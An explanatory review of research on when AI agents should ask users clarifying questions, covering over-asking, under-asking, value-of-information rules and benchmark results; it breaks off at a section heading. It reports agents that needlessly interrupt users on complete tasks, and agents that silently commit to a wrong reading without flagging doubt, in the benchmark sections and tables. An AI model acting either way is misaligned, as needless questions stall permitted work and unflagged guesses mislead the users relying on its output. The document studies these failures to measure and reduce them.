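# Over-asking and under-asking by AI agents given incomplete requests

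## The decision to ask and its two errors

An AI agent is roughly an AI system with tools that let it act (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026), though the field has not agreed on a definition. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can run code, search a folder, query a database or send an email, and it may take a hundred such steps before the user looks at the result. Users describe tasks in ordinary words and often leave out something the agent needs. The agent can then look for the missing information, ask the user, or proceed on a reading that may not match what the user meant (Huang, Li and colleagues, *AM-Bench*, 2026).

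An agent can make two errors when deciding whether to ask the user a question. It over-asks when the task already answers the question, when it could find the answer without the user, or when the answer would not justify the interruption. It under-asks when it proceeds without asking a question that would have justified the interruption. Making an agent ask more on every task reduces under-asking but increases over-asking, so researchers treat the problem as one of calibration, in which the agent should learn to ask on the tasks that need it.

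### What sits between the model and the user

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is therefore a test of a model and a harness together. When Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, the rate of clarification requests varied more across harnesses than across models.

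Some harnesses give the model a tool for asking the user questions. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, this tool is called AskUserQuestion. The model writes a question and some answer options, the developer's application shows them to the user, and the user's choice goes back to the model. Anthropic warns that if a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits this one, the agent cannot ask clarifying questions. Its failure to ask is then no evidence about the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* also distinguishes clarifying questions (which database should the new project use?) from requests for permission (may the agent delete these files?), and only clarifying questions can supply what an incomplete request leaves out.

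Researchers who run thousands of trials cannot have a person available for each one, so they use a second language model to play the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed pieces of information from complete tasks and gave this simulated user both the original task and the removed pieces. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full text of a software issue and had it reply that it lacked the information whenever the issue did not contain the answer. They acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. It is also always available. Tests of this kind measure fairly well how much an answer helps the agent, but they are much less informative about the burden of being asked.

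### One request in three versions

Pu and colleagues give "List top customers" as one example of an incomplete request, since "top" could refer to revenue or the number of orders. Suppose a manager gives a similar request to an agent that can read the company's files.

A complete request from a manager might be, "List our top customers, meaning the ten with the highest invoiced revenue in 2025, in a spreadsheet." Asking what "top" means would only make the manager repeat the definition.

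Now suppose the manager types just "List our top customers", and the shared drive holds a reporting guide that defines top customers as the ten with the highest invoiced revenue in the last financial year. The request is incomplete, but the agent does not need to ask because it can read the guide. Pu and colleagues found such cases when they ran agents on tasks with pieces removed. In some variants, which they label benign, the agents reliably inferred what was missing and succeeded. In software work, the usual example is the location of the file that needs changing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider it redundant to ask the user for this, since the agent can find it in the code.

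Finally, suppose the manager types the same four words and no guide exists. Finance ranks customers by revenue, the support team ranks them by orders, and the two lists share three names. The manager wants to invite people to a dinner and has one of the rankings in mind, but the agent can't find out which by searching. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) presents tasks like this for data-science agents. In one original task, the agent had to predict "count", a column in a bike-sharing dataset. The researchers renamed that column val_1, added a decoy column val_2 with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". Either column is a plausible target, but the scoring accepts only val_1.

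Their paper also defines the ideal behaviour formally. Let *o* be the prompt and data the agent can observe, and let *C(o)* be the set of readings that *o* leaves open. A well-calibrated agent asks if and only if *C(o)* has more than one member. For the manager's request, *C(o)* has one member if the request is complete or if the guide is on the drive, because *o* includes the files. If the request is incomplete and the guide is missing, *C(o)* has two. The rule ignores the time and effort a question takes. That does little harm in the tasks Stoisser and colleagues built, since they kept only those where the choice of reading changes the work. In other tasks, two readings may produce nearly the same list, and then the question may not be worth the manager's time.

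Crossing the need for a question with the agent's choice gives four outcomes:

| | The agent asks | The agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the user can settle it** | Correct: the manager picks revenue or orders | Under-asking: the manager may get a tidy list ranked the wrong way |
| **The request or the files settle it** | Over-asking: the manager repeats what the agent could have read | Correct: the list arrives without an interruption |

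Over-asking is visible at once, because someone has to answer. Under-asking can leave no trace. Stoisser and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents committed to the wrong prediction target on 39 to 63 percent of the ambiguous tasks, about what guessing between two columns would produce. They flagged the ambiguity in none of them. The agents had nobody to ask in this part of the experiment, but nothing prevented them from noting the doubt in their output. (The two OpenAI models have since given way to newer ones, including the GPT-5.6 models that Huang and colleagues tested.)

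### Counting the errors

In an invented example, an agent receives twenty tasks. Ten are complete, and ten are incomplete in a way that only the user can resolve. The agent asks a question on three of the complete tasks and six of the incomplete ones.

The agent's unnecessary-question rate, the share of complete tasks on which it asks, is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. Its missed-question rate, the share of incomplete tasks on which it does not ask, is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. Statisticians call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The agent chose correctly on seven complete tasks and six incomplete ones, so its accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. This count excludes requests like the one with the reporting guide because researchers disagree on whether such requests are complete or incomplete. A benchmark that labels them incomplete would score a sensible search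 through the files as a missed question.

Write *U* for the unnecessary-question rate and *M* for the missed-question rate. On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks,

accuracy = 1 − (*U* + *M*) / 2.

An agent that asks on every task has *M* = 0, a perfect score on missed questions, even if it never reads the task. But it also has *U* = 1, so its accuracy is 50 percent. An agent that never asks has *U* = 0 and *M* = 1, and it also scores 50 percent. An agent that decides by coin toss gets the same score on average. The two extremes score equally because half of the twenty tasks are complete. If eighteen were complete, the agent that never asks would score 90 percent.

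Real models come close to both extremes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 software issues that human reviewers had judged sufficiently specified and used GPT-4o to write a shortened version of each that left out much of the detail. Agents received one version or the other at random, along with one of three instructions that encouraged questions with varying strength.

| Agent | Unnecessary-question rate | Missed-question rate | Accuracy |
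|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks (hypothetical) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never asks (hypothetical) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate encouragement | 95% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the three instructions | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 3% | 18% | 89% |

Claude Sonnet 4's result shows that a model can keep both errors low if it can tell the two kinds of issue apart. The test was probably easy, though, because the shortening removed code snippets and error messages. Incomplete issues from real users more often include these, so their gaps are harder to spot.

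All three models date from 2024 or 2025, but a newer one can still fail to ask almost every time. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, with no prompt encouraging it to ask, did so on 1.6 percent of one set of vague queries and 2.0 percent of another. Two human annotators judged a sample of 50 queries from each set and thought at least 96 percent called for a question. They could see the complete query beside the vague one, which made the missing information easier for them to spot than for the model, but that hardly accounts for a difference of more than 90 percentage points.

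Two agents can also have one error rate in common and differ on the other. Suppose a second agent asks on six of the ten incomplete tasks, like the first, but also on six of the ten complete ones. Its missed-question rate is the same 40 percent, but its accuracy is 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for the first agent. *CLEAT* (2026), which compares methods for getting agents to clarify, found that methods with similar rates of asking on vague instructions differed substantially in accuracy once complete instructions were also counted.

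Figures from products in use are harder to interpret. Across about 500,000 sessions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but adds that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. That caution is justified, because a complex task can be fully described and a simple one, like the customer list, can lack necessary details. Neither error rate can be calculated from this figure without knowing which sessions needed a question.

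Developers who measure only one of the errors tend to cause the other when they train or tune the agent. Anthropic encountered this problem in its work on web search for its chat product. Testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added queries that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same idea to asking by pairing ambiguous tasks with versions on which the agent should act without asking.

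### What to ask, and when to stop

Both rates record only that the agent asked something, so an agent can score well on the decision to ask and still learn nothing. If the manager's agent replies "Could you tell me more about what you need?", this counts as correct because the task needed a question, but it brings the manager no closer to a list. "Should I rank by revenue or by number of orders?" would have resolved the ambiguity. Stoisser and colleagues count even questions outside the permitted topic, although the answering model refuses them and reveals the prediction target only to an agent that explicitly asks for it.

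In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) treat deciding whether to ask and wording the question as separate skills that a model has to learn together. In their experiments, prompting alone produced neither skill. Models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

The agent must also decide when to stop asking. Once the manager has answered "revenue", the agent could go on to ask which year, how many names and what file format. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests this repeated choice. At each turn, a judge model determines whether the agent's message is a question or a final answer, and a question gets only the information it explicitly requests. An agent that stops too early gives an answer with gaps, while one that keeps asking exhausts the user's patience and may run out of questions the user can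 answer. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of questions the user could answer fell. This is a correlation, and harder tasks may prompt more questions, but it doesn't support the idea that asking more questions is safer.

### Why a question costs more in long unattended work

In a chat, the user is already looking at the screen and can give a one-word answer in a few seconds. Pu and colleagues study what they call long-horizon workflows, in which an agent carries out dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence. A person is available during these workflows, but Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks to involving them, namely interruption, delay and loss of trust.

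Suppose the manager leaves at six in the evening, having told the agent to find the top customers, write a letter to each and load the letters into the mailing system. At ten past six the agent asks what "top" means. The manager must either interrupt dinner to answer or leave the question until morning, in which case the agent loses fifteen hours when it could have been working. After a few evenings like that, the manager may stop delegating such jobs. Pu and colleagues measured how much an agent's performance improved per question, but they did not quantify any of these effects and left accounting for the user's time to future work.

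Most agent work, at least in coding, has been closer to a chat than to an overnight job. Anthropic reported that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

A wrong guess also does more harm when nobody is watching. In the chat, a list ranked the wrong way takes one more message to fix. Overnight, the agent uses the list to write the letters and then mails them, so by nine the wrong customers may have heard from the company. Huang and colleagues therefore advise harness developers to let agents ask questions before any action that depends on an unresolved requirement. For the manager's agent, that means asking before it writes the first letter, and ideally before six o'clock, when the manager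 could still have answered in a few seconds.

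## When a question is worth its cost

The manager's agent can ask what "top" means, or it can rank the customers by whichever measure seems more likely. The better choice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, and let *a* be the probability that the answer to a question is usable, meaning that it arrives in time and settles the matter. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the loss from asking a question, both of which can be measured in minutes of the manager's time.

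If the agent proceeds, the expected cost is *pL*. If it asks, the manager pays *c* whatever happens. A usable answer prevents the error. Without one, the agent falls back on its guess and is still wrong with probability *p*. Asking is therefore cheaper than proceeding when

*c* + (1 − *a*)*pL* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*apL* > *c*.

The left side is the time the question should save. Suppose the manager loses 30 minutes to a wrong list and 4 minutes to a question, including the time it takes to get back to other work.

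| Chance the guess is wrong (*p*) | Chance the answer is usable (*a*) | Expected saving (*apL*) | Cost of asking (*c*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes | Ask |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Proceed |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.4 minutes | 4 minutes | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 minutes | 4 minutes | Proceed |

Dividing both sides by *aL* shows that the agent should ask when *p* is above *c*/(*aL*). This threshold is about 13 percent if every answer is usable and 22 percent if only 60 percent are. An agent with a 20 percent chance of being wrong should therefore ask a manager who always gives a clear answer, but not one who often replies "whatever you think".

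The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the agent will mail letters to everyone on the list, a wrong guess might lead to 300 minutes of apologies, and the threshold falls to 1.3 percent. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two versions of Twenty Questions. In one, the agent identifies an animal for a reward of 1, and in the other it diagnoses a disease for a reward of 10. Each question carries the same penalty in both. In one of their examples, an agent that weighed the stakes kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

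Their method uses a more general quantity, the value of information, which also covers requests with many possible readings. The agent's belief *b* assigns a probability to each reading, and *V*(*b*) is the expected utility of the best action under that belief. The value of a question is the average of *V* over the beliefs that the possible answers would produce, minus *V*(*b*). The agent asks the question when this value exceeds *c*. For the manager's list, the expected utility is −*pL* for acting now and −(1 − *a*)*pL* for acting after a question, so the question's value is *apL*, as before.

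### Why an agent stays silent when it should ask

An agent that follows this rule can still under-ask if it underestimates *p*. Suppose its guess is wrong 30 percent of the time, but it estimates 5 percent. It then expects a question to save 1.5 minutes, less than the 4 minutes the question takes, so it proceeds without asking. The true saving is 9 minutes, so if the answers are usable, the manager loses an average of 5 minutes per task to the agent's overconfidence.

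An agent can also estimate *p* correctly but misjudge *c* or *L*. If it knows it has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, it will still proceed if it counts a question as a loss of more than 9 minutes, or a wrong list as a loss of less than about 13. To the manager, this looks the same as overconfidence, but the remedy is different. An overconfident agent needs better probability estimates, while this one needs better information about the user's time, such as whether the user is busy, and about the consequences of a mistake.

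To tell the two apart, researchers need both the agent's decision and its own estimate of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a suitable design. The agent attaches uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 to every action, and some tasks are labeled by whether the goal is underspecified. Low scores on underspecified tasks would suggest that the agent estimates *p* badly, while high scores followed by action would suggest that the problem is the weighting.

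Dong and colleagues compared the probability their models gave to the most likely answer with how often that answer was right. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 models since replaced by newer ones, were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases. This is worrying because a bad estimate of *p* does the most damage where *L* is large, as in diagnosis.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it sought very few clarifications, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They think the model spent the extra reasoning on composing a better answer instead of on whether to ask. That would mean the fault lay in how it weighed asking against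 answering, but their prompting method keeps no explicit estimate of *p*, so they could not rule out overconfidence.

### From decision theory to language models

Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), as did Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Rao and Daumé applied it to clarification in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), using a neural network to rank candidate questions by their expected value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from an answer that settles the point. The ranking identifies the best candidate question but doesn't determine whether to ask it.

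In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023, published 2025), Zhang and Choi identified requests where asking would help by estimating uncertainty from how similar the possible intents behind a request are. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, credit them with treating a question as useful only if its benefit outweighs the burden of another exchange.

The simplest way to clarify selectively is for the agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues found this competitive, but only after tuning the threshold for each task and cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on Twenty Questions, asking below 0.9 confidence was the best of the simpler strategies when a question cost 0.01 or 0.02. At a cost of 0.10 the best threshold was 0.5, and at 0.20 never asking was best. The rule predicts this shift, since the agent should tolerate more doubt before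 asking when *c* is higher.

Their method needs no such tuning, although someone still has to supply *c*. The language model estimates the probability of each possible intent, simulates the user's replies to several candidate questions, and updates its estimates after each simulated reply. The agent then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting *c*, or acts if no question has a positive value. This method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The exceptions were the two highest values of *c* in the Gemini experiment. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated the value of its questions.

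Other researchers reward a question for the uncertainty it removes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that looks at the result of each tool call and decides whether to question the user. During training, they measured how probable the model found the user's true goal before and after each exchange:

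reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before it.

The reward is zero for asking nothing and can be negative for a question that only adds distracting text. It doesn't account for the user's time, so a question that reveals a trivial detail of the goal still scores higher than asking nothing. Training also requires the true goal, which real users rarely write down.

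They tested the method on customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, with five different models as the agent. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task. The gain was small partly because the agents were weak. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success rose from 15.4 to 17.8 percent, but even giving that agent the user's full intent at the start raised success only to 18 percent, so missing information did not cause most of its failures. In the rule, *L* should include only the loss that an answer would prevent, so an agent that is likely to fail anyway has less reason to interrupt.

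A question can also remove uncertainty without improving the result. Suppose the manager's agent doesn't know which of eight file formats or which of two rankings the manager prefers, and the options in each case are equally likely. Asking about the format removes three bits of uncertainty and asking about the ranking removes one. But the manager can open all eight formats, so only the question about the ranking can improve the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a version of their agent that chose questions by information gain with one that chose them by value of information. On ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the two versions gave answers of similar quality when the first answer was final, but the information-gain version asked noticeably more questions.

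### One method step by step

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, do not rely on the model to say how confident it is. They calculate uncertainty from the tools the agent can use. A tool has named parameters, such as a ranking measure or a year, and each parameter has a set of permitted values. Their SAGE-Agent works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and writes several candidate tool calls, marking any value it cannot determine as unknown.
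2. The agent scores each candidate by multiplying the certainties of its parameters. A filled-in parameter counts as 1, an unknown one with *n* permitted values as 1/*n*, and an unknown one with unlimited values as 0.0001. The agent then divides every score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.
3. If the highest score reaches a set threshold, the agent executes that call.
4. Otherwise the model writes several questions, each about one or more parameters. For each question, the agent groups the candidates by the answer they imply, adds up the highest score in each group and subtracts the highest score overall. This is the question's expected value of perfect information.
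5. The agent subtracts a penalty, λ, for every time it has already asked about the same parameter.
6. It asks the best remaining question, unless that question's value is below a fraction α of the highest candidate score or the agent has used up its allowance of questions. In either case it executes the leading candidate.
7. The answer rules out some values, and the agent scores the candidates again. If a call fails when executed, the agent repairs it or asks the user about the error.

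For "List our top customers", suppose the model writes four calls: revenue in 2025, orders in 2025, profit in 2025 and revenue in 2024. Every parameter is filled in, so each call scores 1, or 1/4 after the division. A question about the measure splits the calls into three groups and is worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. A question about the year splits them into two groups and is worth 2/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. The agent asks about the measure, and the manager answers "revenue". Two calls remain, each scoring 1/2, so the question about the year is now worth 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. Suri and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the agent continues if a question is worth at least 0.05, and it asks about the year too.

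The paper is inconsistent on two points that matter for implementation. The division in step 2 appears in the algorithm listing but not in the main description. Without it, all four calls would score 1 and the agent would execute one immediately. The appendix also associates a larger α with more questions, but under the stopping rule a larger α makes the agent stop sooner.

The method also leaves out part of the rule. It treats every wrong call as equally bad, so *L* is the same for a harmless mistake and a serious one. It also penalizes only repeat questions about the same parameter, so the manager's agent may ask once about the year even if both years produce the same ten customers.

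Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests involving documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, it got 59.7 percent of tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task, while the best competing method got 55.7 percent right and asked 2.56. On complete requests, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, only 0.31 fewer than on ambiguous ones. With Qwen2.5-14B, it asked 0.93 on complete requests and 1.41 on ambiguous ones. Both models are now old. These averages suggest that the method reduces questions in general more than it directs them to the tasks that need them, though a few tasks with many questions could account for much of the averages.

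The penalty for repeats seems to remove unnecessary questions. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the number of questions by 18 to 27 percent, depending on the type of request, while the accuracy measures changed by less than 3 percent.

### Testing the rule's assumptions

The rule needs a value for *c*, and researchers have mostly invented one. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience interruptions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply no penalty to a message within a word limit and an increasing penalty beyond it. Ta and colleagues penalize the number of tokens the assistant writes and add separate penalties for ineffective questions. A penalty based on length is small for a five-word question, even if the user has to search through old contracts for an hour to answer it.

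A rough estimate of *c* is often enough, though. With *p* at 0.3 and *L* at 30 minutes, asking is right whenever *c* is below 9 minutes, so the agent doesn't need to know whether it is 2 or 6. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm, because asking and not asking lose about the same amount of time there on average. If the agent assumes 4 minutes and the truth is 10, it asks and wastes one minute on average. Large errors can waste much more, as when the agent expects an answer in 4 minutes but sits idle overnight waiting for it.

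*L* is just as uncertain, and it depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If the manager will notice the wrong ranking at once and type "by orders, please", the mistake might lose 3 minutes instead of 30. Even with *p* at 0.3, the expected loss is then 0.9 minutes, and the agent should send the list without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, estimates the value of acting and then receiving a correction as well as the value of asking first. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, they let the simulated user correct wrong answers. REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. But the simulated user checked each answer against the true intent, and a real manager may not notice that the ranking is wrong.

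The agent may also be able to find the answer without asking. *Clarify the User or Verify the World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench by where the missing information was. In 89.1 percent of them it was in the environment, for example in a reservation record or an airline's policy, and in 10.9 percent it was with the user. τ-bench tasks are built around databases, so the environment's share may be lower in other kinds of work.

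The agent can also search for the answer before asking. Suppose asking would be worthwhile and the user always gives a usable answer. If a question costs *c*, and a search costs *s* and finds the answer with probability *f*, then searching first and asking only if the search fails costs *s* + (1 − *f*)*c* on average. This is less than the cost of asking straight away when *s* < *fc*. For example, if a question costs the equivalent of 4 minutes and a search has an even chance of finding the answer, the agent should search first if the search costs less than the equivalent of 2 minutes.

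Li and colleagues' agent, PROUR, chooses between the options without estimating these costs. It generates several readings of the user's goal and, for each one, a probability distribution over its next action. If the readings call for different actions, PROUR asks the user. If they agree well enough but the next action is still uncertain, it checks the environment. Otherwise it acts. With Qwen3-8B in the main roles, PROUR succeeded on 28.17 percent of tasks on average, the highest rate among the methods they compared. However, it can interrupt the user with a question it could have answered by checking the environment. For example, if the reporting guide is on the manager's shared drive but the agent has not yet opened it, the two readings call for different actions, so PROUR asks the manager.

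The rule also treats each question separately, which can lead to mistakes when questions interact. Suppose the agent is unsure of both the measure and the year, each guess has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, and the list is useless if either guess is wrong. The chance of a useless list is 51 percent, so with *L* at 30 minutes, proceeding loses 15.3 minutes on average. If each question takes 7 minutes, asking only about the measure leaves an expected loss of 9 minutes, for a total of 16, which is worse than proceeding. Asking about both takes 14 minutes, which is better than proceeding. An agent that looks only one question ahead will therefore proceed when it should have asked both questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

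One remedy is to put both questions in a single message, which probably disrupts the manager less than two separate ones. Another is to judge a question by everything that follows it. During training, *CLEAT* samples how the rest of the task goes from the same point in a conversation, both after asking and after proceeding without asking. It compares the results, including any penalty the benchmark applies for interaction. This also accounts for the value of later questions, but it requires an environment that can replay the same situation many times.

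The most general treatment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which the agent must infer a hidden state from what it observes. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) treat the user's intended task as the hidden state and the conversation as evidence about it. The best policy then accounts for whole sequences of questions, but computing it exactly is infeasible for open-ended language. Dai and colleagues use the model to build tests in shopping, coding and professional work. On average, the language models they tested recovered the intended task only 22 to 32 percent of the time, either because they acted too early or because their questions didn't resolve the ambiguity.

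Finally, a fixed *c* treats the tenth question the same as the first, which ignores the loss of trust that Pu and colleagues describe. The rule can account for this loss if *c* rises with each question. If *c* is 4 minutes for the first question, 7 for the second and 10 for the third, and each question would save 9 minutes, the agent should ask two and guess the rest. SAGE-Agent's penalty does not account for the loss, because it is zero for ten questions about ten different parameters.

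Too many questions can hurt the result even when the user never gets annoyed. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions their agent could ask a simulated user. Average success rose from about 15 percent with no questions to over 21 percent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges filled the agent's input with irrelevant text. An agent should probably stop asking sooner with a real user, but none of these experiments measured how quickly people lose patience.

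## Complete tasks as a test for unnecessary questions

Suppose the manager's agent responds to every request for a customer list by asking, "Should I rank by revenue or by number of orders?" The agent would get a perfect score on a test made up only of requests that don't specify the ranking.

Researchers can catch some needless questions even when tasks are incomplete. Pu and colleagues use a judge model to flag questions about information that the task still contains. The judge would flag the manager's agent for asking about a file format that the request specifies. It would not flag the question about the ranking, because the ranking is missing from those requests, so only complete tasks can show that the agent asks about it out of habit.

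### One task in two versions

The complete tasks should otherwise resemble the incomplete ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a range of simulated users, agents asked more often on tasks that also failed with the original wording of the request. They asked 31 percent of the time on these tasks, against 26 percent on the others, when the task required an action, and 7.5 against 2.9 percent when it required finding information. Difficulty alone may therefore lead to more questions. If the incomplete tasks in a test were also harder, an agent could ask more often on them without noticing that anything was missing.

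A paired design avoids this problem. Researchers remove something from a complete task to make an incomplete version, then give agents both versions with the same tools, instructions and option to ask. Apart from chance, any difference in how often the agents ask must come from the edit.

Agents must be able to ask questions in both the complete and incomplete versions of a task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' main experiment measured how much answers help, and agents that received the complete issue had no way to ask. Those runs measure how well an agent does with all the information, but they cannot measure how often it asks unnecessary questions. Huang and colleagues likewise match incomplete runs to complete ones to estimate how much clarification would have helped.

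*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested five models in three simulated environments under three conditions: a full task with the option to ask questions, a corrupted task with that option, and the same corrupted task without it. Each model ran 150 episodes per environment and condition, for a total of 6,750 across all five models, and matched episodes began from the same state. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether agents ask more when something is missing, and comparing the last two shows whether asking helps. The corruption is sometimes mild, though. One household task, "put a kettle in the shelf", becomes "kettle shelf", which arguably still contains everything the agent needs.

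### Six models on 500 software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents ask questions about both full and summarized software issues. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must change a Python project's code so that a set of tests passes. The agents worked in OpenHands, a harness that lets them edit files and run commands.

The neutral instruction told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead "without asking unnecessary questions". The second, moderate encouragement, told it to check carefully for missing details and to skip questions only if it was sure it had everything. The third, strong encouragement, added that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

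The table gives the unnecessary-question rate (*U*) and the missed-question rate (*M*) for each model.

| Model | Neutral *U* | Neutral *M* | Moderate *U* | Moderate *M* | Strong *U* | Strong *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 10% | 42% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 24% | 9% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 2% | 90% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 8% | 83% | 4% | 94% |
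| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 95% | 9% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 70B with strong encouragement asked questions on 93 percent of the complete issues, which needed none. It would rank as the best agent in the table on the incomplete issues alone, because it missed only 6 percent of the questions it should have asked.

Smaller differences in *U* matter too if most real tasks are complete. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are incomplete, an agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5's rates under moderate encouragement would ask on 91 of the incomplete tasks and 216 of the complete ones, so 70 percent of its interruptions would be unnecessary. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4's rates under strong encouragement would ask on 82 of the incomplete tasks and 27 of the complete ones, so only 25 percent would be unnecessary. A user might well accept nine more missed questions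 to avoid 189 unnecessary interruptions.

### Willingness and discrimination

An agent's asking rates on the two versions reflect how readily it asks in general, and how well it tells incomplete tasks from complete ones. It asks on a share 1 − *M* of incomplete tasks and a share *U* of complete ones. The average of these shares can serve as a measure of its willingness to ask, and the difference as a measure of its discrimination:

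willingness = ((1 − *M*) + *U*) / 2

discrimination = (1 − *M*) − *U*

Statisticians call the second formula Youden's index. It equals 1 for an agent that asks on every incomplete task and never on a complete one, and 0 for an agent that asks equally often on both. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks, accuracy is (1 + discrimination) / 2. Unlike accuracy, discrimination does not change with the share of complete tasks in the test.

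Applied to the six models, the formulas give these values, with willingness in percent and discrimination in percentage points:

| Model | Neutral: willingness | Neutral: discrimination | Moderate: willingness | Moderate: discrimination | Strong: willingness | Strong: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 48 | 34 | 48 | 43 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10 | 19 | 58 | 67 | 63 | 54 |
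| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 50 | 39 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | −3 | 93 | −4 | 94 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate encouragement doubled Llama 3.1 70B's willingness to ask, but its discrimination stayed near zero because it asked about nearly every issue, complete or not. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 became somewhat more willing to ask, and its discrimination rose from 48 to 79 points because it asked about more of the incomplete issues and fewer of the complete ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the instructions encouraged it to ask, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

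If each model was given all 500 issues under each instruction, with about half in each version, the standard error of a discrimination value is at most about 4.5 points. Llama's three values are therefore indistinguishable from zero, while Claude Sonnet 4's improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Low discrimination can also result from low willingness. An agent that asks on 10 percent of all tasks in a balanced test can reach a discrimination of at most 20 points, and only if it never asks on complete tasks. In general, the maximum is twice the willingness or twice the percentage of tasks on which the agent doesn't ask, whichever is lower. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never asked on a complete issue and so reached its maximum, but this was only 19 points because it rarely asked. With moderate encouragement to ask, its discrimination rose to 67 points.

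With neutral instructions, Llama 3.1 70B asked on about 45 percent of issues, which would have allowed a discrimination of up to 89 points, but it scored −3. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under these instructions, so its maximum was zero, and the experiment cannot show whether it could tell the two kinds of issue apart.

### What the software test can miss

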